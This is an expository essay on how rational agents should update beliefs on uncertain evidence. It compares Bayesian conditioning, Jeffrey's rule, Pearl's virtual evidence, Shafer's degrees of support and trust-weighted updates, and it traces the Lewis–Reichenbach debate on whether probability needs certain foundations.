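# Graded Confidence and Binary Trust in Evidence

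## How the standard rule makes evidence certain

Evidence is information that bears on whether a claim is true. People get it from their senses, instruments, other people and memory, all of which sometimes mislead. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and rational belief, therefore ask how far a rational agent should rely on evidence that might be wrong. One policy is binary trust, where the agent either treats the evidence as certain or discards it. The alternative is graded confidence, where the agent gives the evidence, or its source, a degree of trust anywhere between none and full.

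Most of the formal work on this choice is in Bayesian epistemology, a theory of degrees of belief that goes back to an essay by Thomas Bayes published in 1763. Its standard rule for learning assigns a degree of confidence to every hypothesis but treats the evidence itself as certain.

### Credences and conditioning

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the laws of probability, which require that credences in a claim and in its denial add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out a common betting argument for this requirement. Someone with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Together the tickets would cost $105 and be certain to return only $100.

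The credence an agent has before some evidence arrives is the prior. The agent also has conditional credences, which say how probable one thing is on the supposition of another. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, with P standing for the agent's credence,

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided P(E) is above 0.

Under the standard rule for learning, called conditioning or conditionalization, an agent who learns E should set their new credence in H equal to their old credence in H given E.

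### The fire alarm

Suppose the probability of a fire in a building on a given night is 0.001. The alarm sounds in 99% of fires and on 2% of nights without a fire, for example because of burnt toast or a wiring fault. Before the night begins, there are four possibilities, and conditioning changes their probabilities as follows.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after learning that the alarm sounded |
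|---|---|---|
| Fire, alarm sounds | 0.00099 | 0.047 |
| No fire, alarm sounds | 0.01998 | 0.953 |
| Fire, alarm silent | 0.00001 | 0 |
| No fire, alarm silent | 0.97902 | 0 |

The agent first assigns probability 0 to every possibility in which the alarm stayed silent. The probabilities of the two remaining possibilities add up to only 0.02097, so the agent multiplies both by about 48 to make them add up to 1. This keeps their ratio the same. After the alarm, the probability of fire is about 4.7%.

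Bayes' theorem gives the same number without the table:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here that is 0.99 × 0.001 divided by 0.02097. The rule also has a version for odds, which is often easier to use: new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a report if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For the alarm it is 0.99 / 0.02, or 49.5. The old odds of fire were 1 to 999, so the new odds are 49.5 to 999, roughly 1 to 20.

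So the alarm is strong evidence of a fire, but a fire is still unlikely because fires are so rare. The textbook chapter *Further Constraints on Rational Belief* works through a cancer test with the same structure. The prior probability of cancer is 0.02, and the test is positive in 95% of people with cancer and 10% of people without it. The probability of cancer given a positive result is then 0.16, which is lower than many people, including trained physicians, think at first.

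The example treats its two claims very differently. "There is a fire" gets a graded credence, 4.7%, which further evidence can raise or lower, while "The alarm sounded" gets credence 1. The 2% false-alarm rate doesn't reduce that certainty, because it measures how often the alarm sounds without a fire, not how likely the listener is to have mistaken a neighbour's television for the alarm. The table has no row for that mistake, and after conditioning, the agent gives it no credence.

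### What the rule assumes about learning

This certainty follows from the rule itself, because replacing H with E makes the new credence in E equal to P(E | E), which is always 1. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in the chapter *Probability* of an online textbook, proves that conditioning is equivalent to the combination of certainty, meaning that the credence in E becomes 1, and rigidity, meaning that credences conditional on E do not change.

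Jeffrey uses a bag of jelly beans to show that the first can hold without the second. Half the green beans are lime and half are mint, so before drawing one, the agent's credence in mint given green is 1/2. The agent then draws a bean and sees that it is a particular shade of green. Mint is twice as common as lime among beans of that shade, so the right credence in mint is now 2/3. The agent is certain that the bean is green, but conditioning on "green" gives 1/2 because it leaves out the shade, which the agent also saw. If the agent had instead learned the color from a telegram that said only "Green", sent by a completely reliable source, conditioning would have been correct.

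Because certainty and rigidity are separate, an agent can give up certainty and keep rigidity, which is how Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence works.

The agent should also choose an E that describes the observation, including how it came about. The statistician Dennis Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, distinguishes "F is true" from "F is known to be true" and illustrates the difference with a crime. Forensic evidence shows that the criminal has a certain property, and a man named Smith turns out to have it. A police officer may have heard the description and remembered Smith, or the police may have gone through their files until they found someone who matched. The two routes give different probabilities that Smith is guilty, although the fact about Smith is the same.

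Applying this advice to the alarm means replacing "the alarm sounded" with "I heard a noise like the alarm". The table now has a row for the television, and "the alarm sounded" becomes one more graded hypothesis. But the new sentence still goes to 1, as the old one did. Michael Rescorla (2016), in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, has two further doubts about retreating to appearances. People are arguably fallible even about their own present states of mind. And scientists actually use data about the outside world, such as ammeter readings, the distribution of fossils and rates of disease. A theory of evidence that allowed only reports of how things look would fit very little of science.

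### Certainty that later evidence cannot remove

Many statements of the rule avoid the problem by assuming that E is true. In an early version that Rescorla quotes, Frank Ramsey writes of "the fact observed", and later authors write of what an agent learns "for sure". Read strictly, these versions give no guidance to an agent who has conditioned on a falsehood. Rescorla calls this misplaced certainty and argues that the rule has to cover it, since perception, testimony, memory, introspection and even abstract reasoning can all produce it.

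After an agent conditions on E, E has credence 1 and its denial has credence 0. Suppose the agent then receives further evidence F, which has a credence above 0. The part of F's probability that lies outside E must be 0, so P(E and F) equals P(F), and P(E | F) = P(F) / P(F) = 1. Conditioning on any such F therefore leaves E at credence 1.

Suppose the listener's neighbour says in the morning that the noise came from her television, and that she would say this in 90% of cases where there was a noise but no alarm and in 1% of cases where the alarm sounded. Her statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 90 for the alarm. A listener who went to bed with credence 0.99 that the alarm had sounded (odds of 99 to 1) drops to about 0.52 (odds of 1.1 to 1). A listener who conditioned on the alarm stays at 1 and has to conclude that the neighbour is lying or confused. This listener would also have to reject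 any contrary evidence from the fire brigade, the building's log or the manufacturer's engineer.

Working scientists meet the same difficulty. In *Bayesian defeat of certainties* (2024), Rescorla mentions a researcher who conditions on an experimental outcome and then learns that a laboratory assistant misreported the measurement. The same article describes John, who is waiting for the result of a test for a disease with a base rate of 2.5%. The test is 95% accurate for both sick and healthy people. John reads the result as positive and raises his credence in the disease to 19/58, about 33%. Then he rereads the report and finds that the result was negative. His credence should drop to 1/742, about 0.1%. But he has already given "the test was negative" a credence of 0, so applying the formula for conditional credence would require dividing by zero.

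The proof covers only propositions with probability above 0, which leaves a way out. Probability theory already needs a way to condition on propositions of probability 0. An asteroid's exact velocity can take uncountably many values, nearly all of them with probability 0, and an astronomer may still want to update on one of them. Andrei Kolmogorov supplied the mathematics in 1933, and Rescorla uses it to let John recover. John keeps the conditional credences he had before he opened the report and adopts the one for a negative result.

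The repair works, but John's unconditional credences after the first reading do not determine the figure of 1/742. The mathematics would equally allow 0.5 or 0.9999, and Rescorla has to add a separate norm, a generalized form of rigidity, to rule those out. John's confidence in a positive result also goes from 0.0725 to 1 and then to 0. He can reject his first reading only by trusting the second one absolutely, so the approach makes trust reversible in this case but keeps it binary.

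### Cromwell's rule

A well-known rule of thumb warns against this position. Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 asked the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". *Cromwell's Law*, on Understanding Uncertainty, a website once run by statisticians at Cambridge, states that nobody should assign probability 1 to anything that logic cannot demonstrate, or probability 0 to anything that logic cannot refute.

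Lindley gives the same reason in terms of probability 0. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by another number, so a prior of 0 stays 0. He imagines a scientist who is certain that a sequence of ones and zeros behaves like tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, this scientist still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one, which obeys the laws of probability but is absurd. A scientist who had left some credence on other values for the chance of a one would have learned from the zeros.

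Taken literally, Cromwell's rule forbids giving credence 1 to the claim that the alarm sounded, because that claim is not a truth of logic. Yet conditioning gives it credence 1, and its denial credence 0, as soon as the agent learns it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes this clash as an objection to a close relative of Cromwell's rule, and adds that defenders can answer by replacing conditioning with Jeffrey's rule. Lindley's 1980 version avoids the conflict by covering only quantities the scientist does not yet know. What the scientist already knows has probability 1 by the first law on Lindley's list. The rule then protects hypotheses but not evidence. It is hard to see what justifies the difference, since a misread dial can lock a scientist into a belief as firmly as a dogmatic prior can.

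There are still reasons to treat evidence as certain. Lindley proves, for statistical models, a bound that holds for any proposition. If the proposition's probability falls short of 1 by some small amount, treating it as certain shifts every other probability by less than twice that amount. With 99% confidence in the alarm, the error in the probability of fire is below two percentage points. That is a loose bound when the probability itself is 4.7%, though the actual error here is far smaller. Rescorla adds that statistics, economics, robotics and cognitive science all rely on conditioning and have done well with it. The shortcut usually does little harm when the agent takes it, but it does harm later if new evidence counts against E, as the neighbour's did.

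### How evidence goes wrong

The example of the neighbour's television involved an ordinary mistake, but evidence can also fail in other ways. An instrument may malfunction, so that its reading no longer depends on what it should measure. In an illusion, the senses work normally but something looks different from how it is, as when a white wall looks red under a red lamp. A person may deceive someone by lying. Someone with a false memory may sincerely recall an event that never happened or that happened differently.

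These failures raise three questions. Must a rational agent be certain of something in order to learn anything, or is uncertain evidence enough? If an agent allows for error, how should a model represent that error, given that a stuck thermometer and a careful liar go wrong in different ways? And how can an agent check evidence against a second source when that source may also be unreliable? A second thermometer may have drifted too, and a second witness may have talked to the first beforehand.

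## Rules for updating on uncertain evidence

An agent can condition only on a sentence they can take as certain, and some observations don't provide one. Richard Jeffrey's standard example, from his 1965 book, is a glimpse of a tablecloth in a poorly lit room. The observer comes away with credence 0.6 that the cloth is green and 0.4 that it is blue. They cannot condition on "the cloth is green" because they aren't certain of it. They probably also cannot say which features of the glimpse made green more likely.

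Several rules cover updating on uncertain evidence. Each takes a number from the observer, such as "80% sure", but the number means something different in each rule. Most disputes about the rules stem from that difference.

### Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey's rule starts from a partition, which is a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and a new credence for each member. The new credence in any hypothesis H is then a weighted average of the old conditional credences. If the members are E1, E2 and so on, and their new credences are x1, x2 and so on,

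new P(H) = P(H | E1) × x1 + P(H | E2) × x2 + ...

Suppose that nine in ten of the household's green cloths are linen, but two in ten of the blue ones. After the glimpse, the credence that this cloth is linen should be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.62. If the observer had become certain that the cloth was green, the weights would have been 1 and 0, and the rule would have given 0.9, the same answer as conditioning.

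Uncertain evidence can leave more than two possibilities open. In *Probability*, Jeffrey describes a pathologist who is unsure of the diagnosis after examining tissue from a pancreatic tumor. Her credence is 1/3 in one kind of cancer, 1/6 in another and 1/2 in a benign tumor. Her credences in five-year survival, given each diagnosis, are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, so her overall credence in survival should be about 0.68.

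The formula follows from the laws of probability if rigidity holds, meaning that the experience does not change the credences conditional on each member of the partition. In the tablecloth example, the glimpse must affect the observer's credence about the material only through the color. If the observer also noticed a sheen typical of linen, the conditional credences of 0.9 and 0.2 would no longer be right, and neither would the resulting 0.62. A finer partition that lists combinations of color and sheen would fix this, but the observer has to notice the problem first, because applying the formula will not reveal it.

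Where rigidity holds, there are good arguments for Jeffrey's rule. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, summarizes one about betting. Armendt proved in 1980 that if an agent follows a different rule, a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent can offer them a series of bets that look fair but guarantee a loss. Skyrms proved in 1987 that agents who follow Jeffrey's rule are safe from this. Munk, Mead and Wood (2022) mention another argument in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, which is that Jeffrey's rule changes the agent's opinions as little as possible. Of all the distributions that give the partition its new credences, it picks the one closest to the old distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

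### Pearl's virtual evidence

In 1988 the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed that the observer supply a likelihood ratio for the experience itself instead of a final credence in E. This ratio multiplies the old odds of E, just as the alarm's ratio multiplied the odds of fire.

Pearl designed the method for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. To enter uncertain evidence about E, the user adds a new variable that depends only on E and marks it as observed. This variable stands for the experience, and the evidence is called "virtual" because the user never has to describe that experience. Since the new variable depends only on E, the credences conditional on E and on its denial don't change, so rigidity holds automatically.

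*Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025) treats adding a child variable as an established way to feed a neural network's predictions into a Bayesian network. If the neural network gives a yes-or-no variable a probability of 0.8, the user adds a child of that variable whose table encodes the 0.8. Only the ratio of the likelihoods in the table matters, so 0.8 and 0.2 multiply the odds by 4, as do 0.4 and 0.1.

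People can sometimes judge such a ratio when they cannot state their evidence. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence*, a paper on decision theory, gives the example of Ann, who has read Tom's review of her thesis but is not certain that it calls the thesis good. She can still judge how much more likely the review is to call it good if the thesis is good than if it isn't.

### What "80% sure" means

Suppose only one in ten of the household's cloths is green and the rest are blue. Before looking, the observer has credence 0.1 that the cloth is green (E) and 0.27 that it is linen (H). They then glimpse the cloth and say they are 80% sure it is green.

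Under Jeffrey's rule, the credence in green becomes 0.8, and the credence in linen becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.76. Under Pearl's method with likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, the odds of green rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a credence of about 0.31, and the credence in linen rises to only about 0.42.

The rules give different answers because the 80% means something different in each. In Jeffrey's rule, it is the observer's final probability that the cloth is green, after taking everything into account, including how rare green cloths are. In Pearl's rule, it describes only the glimpse, and means that a green cloth would look like this four times as often as a blue one. Pearl's rule then accounts for the rarity of green cloths by multiplying the prior odds by this ratio. Either rule can reproduce the other's answer if the observer converts the input. Jeffrey's rule gives Pearl's result with an input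 of 0.31, and Pearl's gives Jeffrey's with a ratio of 36 to 1.

With an input of 0.8 and a prior of 0.5, Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's rule both give 0.8. Their results differ most when the prior is extreme. With the same input, an observer who began 95% confident in green would drop to 80% under Jeffrey's rule but rise to about 99% under Pearl's.

*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) gives a medical example. A disease affects 1% of people, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% certain that it is positive. Jeffrey's rule gives a 12% probability of disease and Pearl's gives 3%. Pearl's figure is lower because his rule combines the 80% with the fact that only about 6% of tests are positive, which leaves the person only about 20% confident that this one was.

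Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correction, in which the agent treats the input as a new state of affairs and adjusts to it, even if it is a surprise. Pearl's rule is described as improvement, in which the agent adds the input to what they already believed. Jeffrey's rule therefore changes nothing when the input equals the existing credence, here 0.1, while Pearl's changes nothing when the likelihoods are equal. An observer who is "50% sure" stays at 0.1 under Pearl's rule but jumps to 0.5 under Jeffrey's. *Partial Markov Categories* (2025) explains that Pearl's update raises the probability of the evidence, and Jeffrey's reduces the distance between the evidence and what the agent predicted. The two rules give the same result when the observation is certain.

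Jacobs admits that "correction" and "improvement" are vague guides to choosing a rule. Munk and colleagues give more definite advice, which is to read the statement of uncertainty literally. In their example, an experiment times a falling ball to measure the strength of gravity and records 0.5 seconds, plus or minus 0.05. This could mean that the true time has a distribution centered on 0.5, in which case Jeffrey's rule applies. Or it could mean that the clock showed 0.5 and that readings from such clocks scatter around the true time, which calls for virtual evidence. Munk and colleagues say that physicists often attach an error to their data without specifying which they mean, and tend to use the equivalent of virtual evidence even where Jeffrey's rule would usually be appropriate.

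Munk and colleagues also found an advantage of Pearl's virtual evidence, which always fits the original model because it only adds a variable to it. A distribution supplied for Jeffrey's rule may be one that no additional evidence could have produced within that model. The formula still gives an answer in that case, but they suggest that it may be better to revise the model or collect better data.

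Specialists also mix up the two approaches. Jacobs (2024), in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, sent a question to about a hundred colleagues in AI and medical statistics and got 17 replies. The question described a disease that affects 5% of people and a test that correctly identifies 90% of the sick and 60% of the healthy, and asked how probable the disease is after two positive results and one negative. Pearl's method multiplies the three likelihoods, which lowers the probability to about 4.3%. Jeffrey's method updates on each result separately and averages the answers, which raises it to about 7.3%.

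Some colleagues used Jeffrey's method to calculate the chance of the three results and then Pearl's to update. Multiplication is correct for three independent tests on one patient. Averaging treats each test as if it came from a different person. The survey was small and informal, and the question deliberately left open whether there was one patient or three, so it mostly shows how easily people assume one or the other without noticing.

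### Whether order matters

Suppose the observer looks at the cloth twice and is 80% sure it is green after one look and 60% sure after the other. If these are inputs to Jeffrey's rule, the final credence in green equals the last input. Updating on 0.8 and then 0.6 gives 0.6, and the reverse order gives 0.8.

Under Pearl's reading, the two looks multiply the odds by 4 and by 1.5. An observer who starts at odds of 1 to 9 reaches 6 to 9, a credence of 0.4, whichever look comes first. Many philosophers have seen the order dependence of Jeffrey's rule as a defect, since the order in which two pieces of information arrive should not usually matter.

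Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, replies that reversing the order of the probabilities does not reverse the order of the experiences. In the cloth example, the experience that moves the observer from 0.1 to 0.8 multiplies the odds of green by 36, so it is strong evidence for green. The one that then moves them from 0.8 to 0.6 multiplies the odds by 0.375, so it is evidence against green. In the reversed sequence, the step from 0.1 to 0.6 multiplies the odds by 13.5 and the step from 0.6 to 0.8 by about 2.7. Both of these experiences favor green, so they cannot be the same two glimpses in a different order. If the original glimpses came in the other order, the observer would drop from 0.1 to about 0.04 and then end at 0.6, as before.

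A new credence reflects all the agent's evidence, old and new, so it cannot by itself represent what the new experience taught. In *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, Wagner traces this point to letters the philosopher Rudolf Carnap wrote to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. The ratio of new odds to old odds can represent what the experience taught. Hartry Field rewrote Jeffrey's rule in terms of such ratios in 1978, and Wagner shows that two updates with fixed odds ratios give the same result in either order, even when they concern different partitions, such as color and material. Ratios of probabilities, which Jeffrey tried, work less well. Wagner found that in one of Jeffrey's examples, an intermediate step produces "probabilities" that add up to 441/437 instead of 1.

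Cassell (2019) argues in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* that Lange's reply creates a problem. If the order of experiences matters and the order of the numbers does not, then Jeffrey's inputs are not the information that the agent receives. Either the rule's results depend on the order of its inputs, or it has the wrong kind of inputs. This objection seems right, but it isn't a reason to abandon the formula. It means that "0.8" doesn't fully describe the evidence unless the prior is also given.

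### The input problem

Carnap had considered a rule like Jeffrey's but gave it up because he could not say where the new credences should come from. Schwarz (2018), in *Imaginary Foundations*, calls this the input problem and says that nobody has found a plausible answer since Carnap raised it in 1957. Jeffrey's rule determines how confident an observer should be that a cloth is linen once they are 60% confident that it is green, but not whether their glimpse of it should have made them 60% confident or 30%, or whether color was the right partition.

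An experience alone can't determine the new credence, because the right credence also depends on background beliefs. Someone who glimpses a cloth that looks green should respond differently if they know that the house contains no green cloths. Field proposed that each type of experience multiplies the prior odds by a fixed ratio, so that the prior and the experience together determine the new credence.

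Repeated experiences cause trouble for this idea, an objection Daniel Garber raised in 1980. In Schwarz's example, a first glance at a cloth raises the credence that it is green from 0.3 to 0.6. A second glance from the same place and in the same light should change very little, because it is like the first in every relevant way. But the first glance multiplied the odds by 3.5, and with a fixed ratio the second would do the same, raising the credence to 0.84. A third would raise it to about 0.95. After ten glances, the observer would be over 99.99% confident of the color of a cloth they still couldn't see properly.

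Two equally inconclusive glances from different angles should count for more than two from the same spot. So the effect of an experience depends on whether it resembles earlier ones, and Schwarz argues that the agent's current credences about ordinary objects may not contain that information. James Hawthorne's model avoids this problem by letting the inputs depend on earlier experiences as well, but then current credences no longer sum up everything the agent has learned. Schwarz's own solution, a robot that becomes certain of its sensory signals, gives up the idea that evidence can be uncertain at every level.

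Jeffrey agreed that there are standards for responding to experience. For example, a chemist can't conclude whatever they like about a solution from the color of a litmus strip. Schwarz objects that Jeffrey's rule includes none of these standards and requires little more than that the agent's credences obey the laws of probability.

Virtual evidence also has an input problem, since the likelihoods have to come from somewhere, but its likelihood ratios can account for dependence between observations. If the same dim light affected both glances, the second would probably look like the first whatever the color, so its likelihood ratio, given the first, is close to 1. The observer needs a model in which the two glances depend on each other. Multiplying the ratios as if the glances were independent would be a modeling mistake that the observer could recognize and fix.

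### Becoming nearly certain of a falsehood

A result by Trpin shows how much damage a poorly chosen input can do. A microbiologist named Freya has a sample of bacteria of either strain A or strain B. She gives each a probability of 0.5, and the sample is in fact strain B. A certain characteristic is present in 75% of the inspectable parts of a strain A sample and in every part of a strain B sample. Freya inspects 40 different parts, and each time her instrument leaves her 70% certain that the characteristic is present.

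It is present every time, and she always thinks it is more likely present than absent. Trpin calls such observations non-misleading. Yet if she enters 0.7 into Jeffrey's rule, her credence in strain A, the false hypothesis, rises to 0.6 after one inspection, 0.8 after five, 0.89 after ten and 0.99 after forty.

Before her first inspection, Freya expects to find the characteristic with probability 0.875, the average of 0.75 under strain A and 1 under the other strain. Ending at 0.7 lowers her confidence in the characteristic, which favors strain A because the characteristic is less likely under that strain. Her expectation never falls below 0.75, so an input of 0.7 is always lower than she expected and moves her toward A every time.

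A better prior would not help, because Trpin proves that her confidence moves in the same direction under any prior that leaves both strains possible. If she began 99% confident in strain B, she would be 53% confident after two inspections. Adding hypotheses doesn't necessarily help either. With four strains that show the characteristic in 90%, 95%, 97% and 100% of parts, a constant confidence of just under 90% still leads to near certainty in the first strain, whichever strain is the true one.

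In the two-strain case, strain B ends up more probable if Freya is always more than 87.5% certain of the characteristic. But at a constant 90%, her credence in B settles at 0.6, however many parts she inspects. It approaches 1 only if she is fully certain each time.

Trpin concludes that agents in this position should not use Jeffrey's rule, despite the betting argument in its favor. Pearl's method gives a very different result with the same 70%. If the instrument gives this signal with probability 0.7 when the characteristic is present and 0.3 when it is absent, each inspection multiplies the odds of strain B by 7/6. After forty independent inspections, Freya is about 99.8% confident in strain B, which is the correct strain.

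This comparison suggests that the problem is more in the input than in the formula. On Jeffrey's reading, 0.7 should already take into account Freya's knowledge that the characteristic is common in both strains. If she was at 0.875 before looking and is at 0.7 afterwards, the look counted as evidence against the characteristic by a factor of 3. Forty such looks at parts that all have the characteristic would mean extraordinarily bad luck or a bad instrument, so it is not surprising that they mislead her. It seems much more likely that the 0.7 describes her instrument and that she has entered it into the wrong rule. Trpin's example is still a fair warning, because people and machines usually report confidence without saying whether it already includes background knowledge, and the error grows with every observation.

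### Whether uncertain evidence is worth waiting for

If uncertain evidence can mislead this badly, an agent might prefer to decide without it. But when evidence is certain, a classical theorem shows that, under some conditions, a rational agent who can get it freely before making a decision should expect to do at least as well by waiting for it. The evidence might improve the decision, and if it wouldn't change the decision, it does no harm.

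The same reasoning applies to a glimpse of the tablecloth. Suppose someone offers a bet that pays $100 if the cloth is green and costs $40 if it is blue. At a credence of 0.1, the bet has an expected loss of $26, so the observer should decline. But suppose they can look first, and the cloth will look greenish with probability 0.8 if it is green and 0.2 if it is blue. If it looks greenish, their credence rises to 0.31 and the bet has an expected gain of about $3. The cloth will look greenish 26% of the time, so the chance to look is worth about 80 cents in advance, even though looking will never make the observer confident that the cloth is green.

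Graves extended the classical theorem to Jeffrey's rule in 1989. As *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* explains, the argument adds propositions about the agent's own future credences, such as "I will be 80% confident that the cloth is green". After the observation, the agent is certain of one of these. Under some conditions, conditioning on that proposition has the same effect as applying Jeffrey's rule to the original question, so the theorem still applies.

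The paper argues against this step and in favor of virtual evidence, which keeps the uncertain evidence uncertain. The agent need only consider the possible pieces of virtual evidence and a likelihood ratio for each, without forming opinions about their own future opinions. If the possible pieces form a partition, the expected value of waiting is never negative.

Neither version gives Freya a guarantee. The theorems concern what an agent should expect in advance, by their own credences. They assume that the agent will interpret the evidence properly, so an agent who expects to enter the wrong number has no guarantee.

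### Degrees of support

Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's both represent the observer's beliefs as probabilities, so any credence the observer doesn't give to green must go to blue. The statistician Glenn Shafer proposed an alternative in 1976. In *Learning with Confidence*, Richardson (2025) describes it as an attempt to represent ignorance better and to allow for evidence that doesn't establish anything with certainty.

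In Shafer's theory, evidence can support a proposition to a degree between 0 and 1 without supporting its denial at all. If a glimpse supports green to degree 0.8, the remaining 0.2 is uncommitted and is assigned to "green or blue" rather than to blue alone. Degrees of support for a proposition and its denial can therefore add up to less than 1.

Two independent pieces of evidence for the same proposition, with support a and b, combine to give support of a + b − ab. For example, support of 0.8 and 0.6 combines to 0.92, in either order. The first piece leaves 0.2 uncommitted, and the second leaves 0.4 of that, which is 0.08. Shafer defined a weight of evidence, proportional to −log(1 − a), so that the weights of independent pieces add when the pieces are combined.

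Shafer's theory has a different account of belief, but it comes close to Pearl's when the agent starts with ordinary probabilities. In that case, under Shafer's rule for combining evidence, support of degree a for a proposition multiplies its odds by 1/(1 − a). Support of 0.8 for green multiplies its odds by 5, which raises the credence from 0.1 to about 0.36. Richardson notes that Shafer's way of representing uncertainty has since fallen out of fashion. But the idea that evidence can have a strength separate from the probability of its content does not depend on that representation.

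### Trust in an observation

Richardson's theory separates the probability of a claim from the trust an agent places in an observation of it, which Richardson calls the learner's confidence. An agent ignores an observation it has no trust in and fully incorporates one it trusts completely.

The trust someone places in a message can differ from the probability they assign to its content. If an unreliable source tells someone that Paris is in France, they should place little trust in the message and still be almost certain that Paris is in France. How noisy a source is, as measured by its past errors, should influence trust, but Richardson argues that noise and trust are also distinct. Someone training a program to screen job applications might give little weight to perfectly accurate records of past hiring, because they don't want the program to repeat discriminatory decisions.

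The simplest of Richardson's rules mixes the old credences with the ones that conditioning would give. With trust t,

new P(H) = (1 − t) × P(H) + t × P(H | E)

Trust of 0.5 in an observation of a green cloth raises the credence in green from 0.1 to 0.55, halfway to certainty. Repeating the observation with the same trust raises it half of the remaining way. Trust of s and then t in independent observations of the same thing is equivalent to a single trust of s + t − st, which is Shafer's formula. Richardson proves that for a large family of such rules, trust can be measured on a scale where it adds up, like Shafer's weight of evidence. The family includes Kalman gain, which sets how far a new sensor reading moves an estimate, and the training of neural networks. Each training step adjusts a network slightly to fit an example better, so the number of repetitions acts as a degree of trust.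 Duplicates in a dataset can therefore give an example more trust than anyone intended.

The order of observations can still matter when they are about different things. Richardson addresses this by treating them as arriving together, alternating very small steps toward each. If the agent places equally high trust in two contradictory observations, such as "the cloth is green" and "the cloth is not green", its credence in green ends near 0.5.

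The theory describes how trust behaves, but in most cases it does not determine how much trust an observation deserves. An input number also cannot be carried over from one rule to another. The results below are for the tablecloth example, with a prior of 0.1 for green and an input of 0.8.

| Rule | What 0.8 stands for | Credence in green | Credence in linen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey | Final credence in green | 0.80 | 0.76 |
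| Pearl | Likelihood of the glimpse if green, against 0.2 if blue | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Shafer | Support for green, with 0.2 uncommitted | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Richardson's mixture | Fraction of the way to certainty in green | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Richardson classifies Jeffrey's rule as a full-trust update, like conditioning, although its result here is close to that of Richardson's mixture. The 0.8 is part of what the agent learns, not a limit on how far they accept it. The agent adopts exactly 0.8, whatever they thought before. Applying the rule again with the same input changes nothing, because the agent has already accepted the input in full. The update also destroys information, since observers who began at 0.1 and at 0.95 both end at 0.8, and neither could work out from their new credences where they had started.

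An agent can be uncertain about a claim and also about how far to trust a source's report on it. Suppose an agent has credence 0.1 that a cloth is green, and a colleague looks at it and says that it is 80% likely to be green. Jeffrey's rule with 0.8 would replace the agent's credence with the colleague's. An agent who only half trusts the colleague could move halfway, to 0.45.

Jeffrey could fairly easily accept this description of the rule. If the 0.8 is the observer's own considered judgment of the color, it already accounts for the bad light and the rarity of green cloths, so they don't need to discount it further. The description matters when the number comes from another source, such as an instrument or another person, because the observer still has to decide how far to believe it.

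## Whether anything has to be certain

An agent who half trusts a colleague's report needs a reason for trusting it that far. The reason might be the colleague's past record, but the agent may be unsure of that record too, and of whatever supports it. Since the 1920s, philosophers have disagreed about whether such a series of reasons has to end in something certain.

### Lewis, Reichenbach and endless chains

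The American philosopher Clarence Irving Lewis argued in 1929 that something has to be certain. He thought the certainties were sense data, the immediate contents of experience, such as a patch of green in someone's visual field. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, wrote to him in 1930 to disagree, and they were still arguing at a symposium in December 1951. By then Lewis had summarized his position: "If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain." Reichenbach thought we have only "an elastic net of probability relations, floating in open space".

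Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) reconstruct Lewis's argument in *The Probabilistic Regress*. David Hume had reached a conclusion similar to Lewis's two centuries earlier.

1. To call a claim probable is to call it probable given some other claim that supports it.
2. If the supporting claim is only probable, it needs support as well, and so on.
3. The probability of the first claim is the product of all the probabilities along the chain.
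4. If the chain never ends, that product is 0.
5. Some claims have a probability above 0, so their chains must end in something certain.

Reichenbach rejected the third step, because a claim can be true even when its support is false. Suppose a shop is open with probability 0.9 if its lights are on and 0.2 if they are off. Someone who is unsure about the lights has to count both cases. If a is the probability of a claim when its support is true, and b is its probability when its support is false, then

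P(claim) = b + (a − b) × P(support).

Lewis counted only a × P(support). The difference is small for a single link. If the lights are on with probability 0.9, the formula gives 0.83 for the shop being open, and Lewis's multiplication gives 0.81. The difference grows in a longer chain, as the table below shows with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 at every link.

| Links | Product of the 0.9s | Full formula, last claim false | Full formula, last claim true |
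|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

As the chain gets longer, the product tends to 0, but the full formula tends to 2/3, whatever the last claim's probability. If we apply the formula repeatedly, each new link multiplies the last claim's influence by a − b, here 0.7, so that influence shrinks toward 0. What remains is b × (1 + (a − b) + (a − b)² + ...), which adds up to b / (1 − a + b), or 0.2 / 0.3.

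Bertrand Russell made the same mistake as Lewis in a 1948 book. Reichenbach pointed it out in a letter, and Russell admitted it three weeks later. Lewis, however, replied that even with the correction he doubted that an endless chain could settle on any value but 0, and he challenged Reichenbach to prove otherwise. As far as Atkinson and Peijnenburg know, Reichenbach had not taken up the challenge when he died in 1953.

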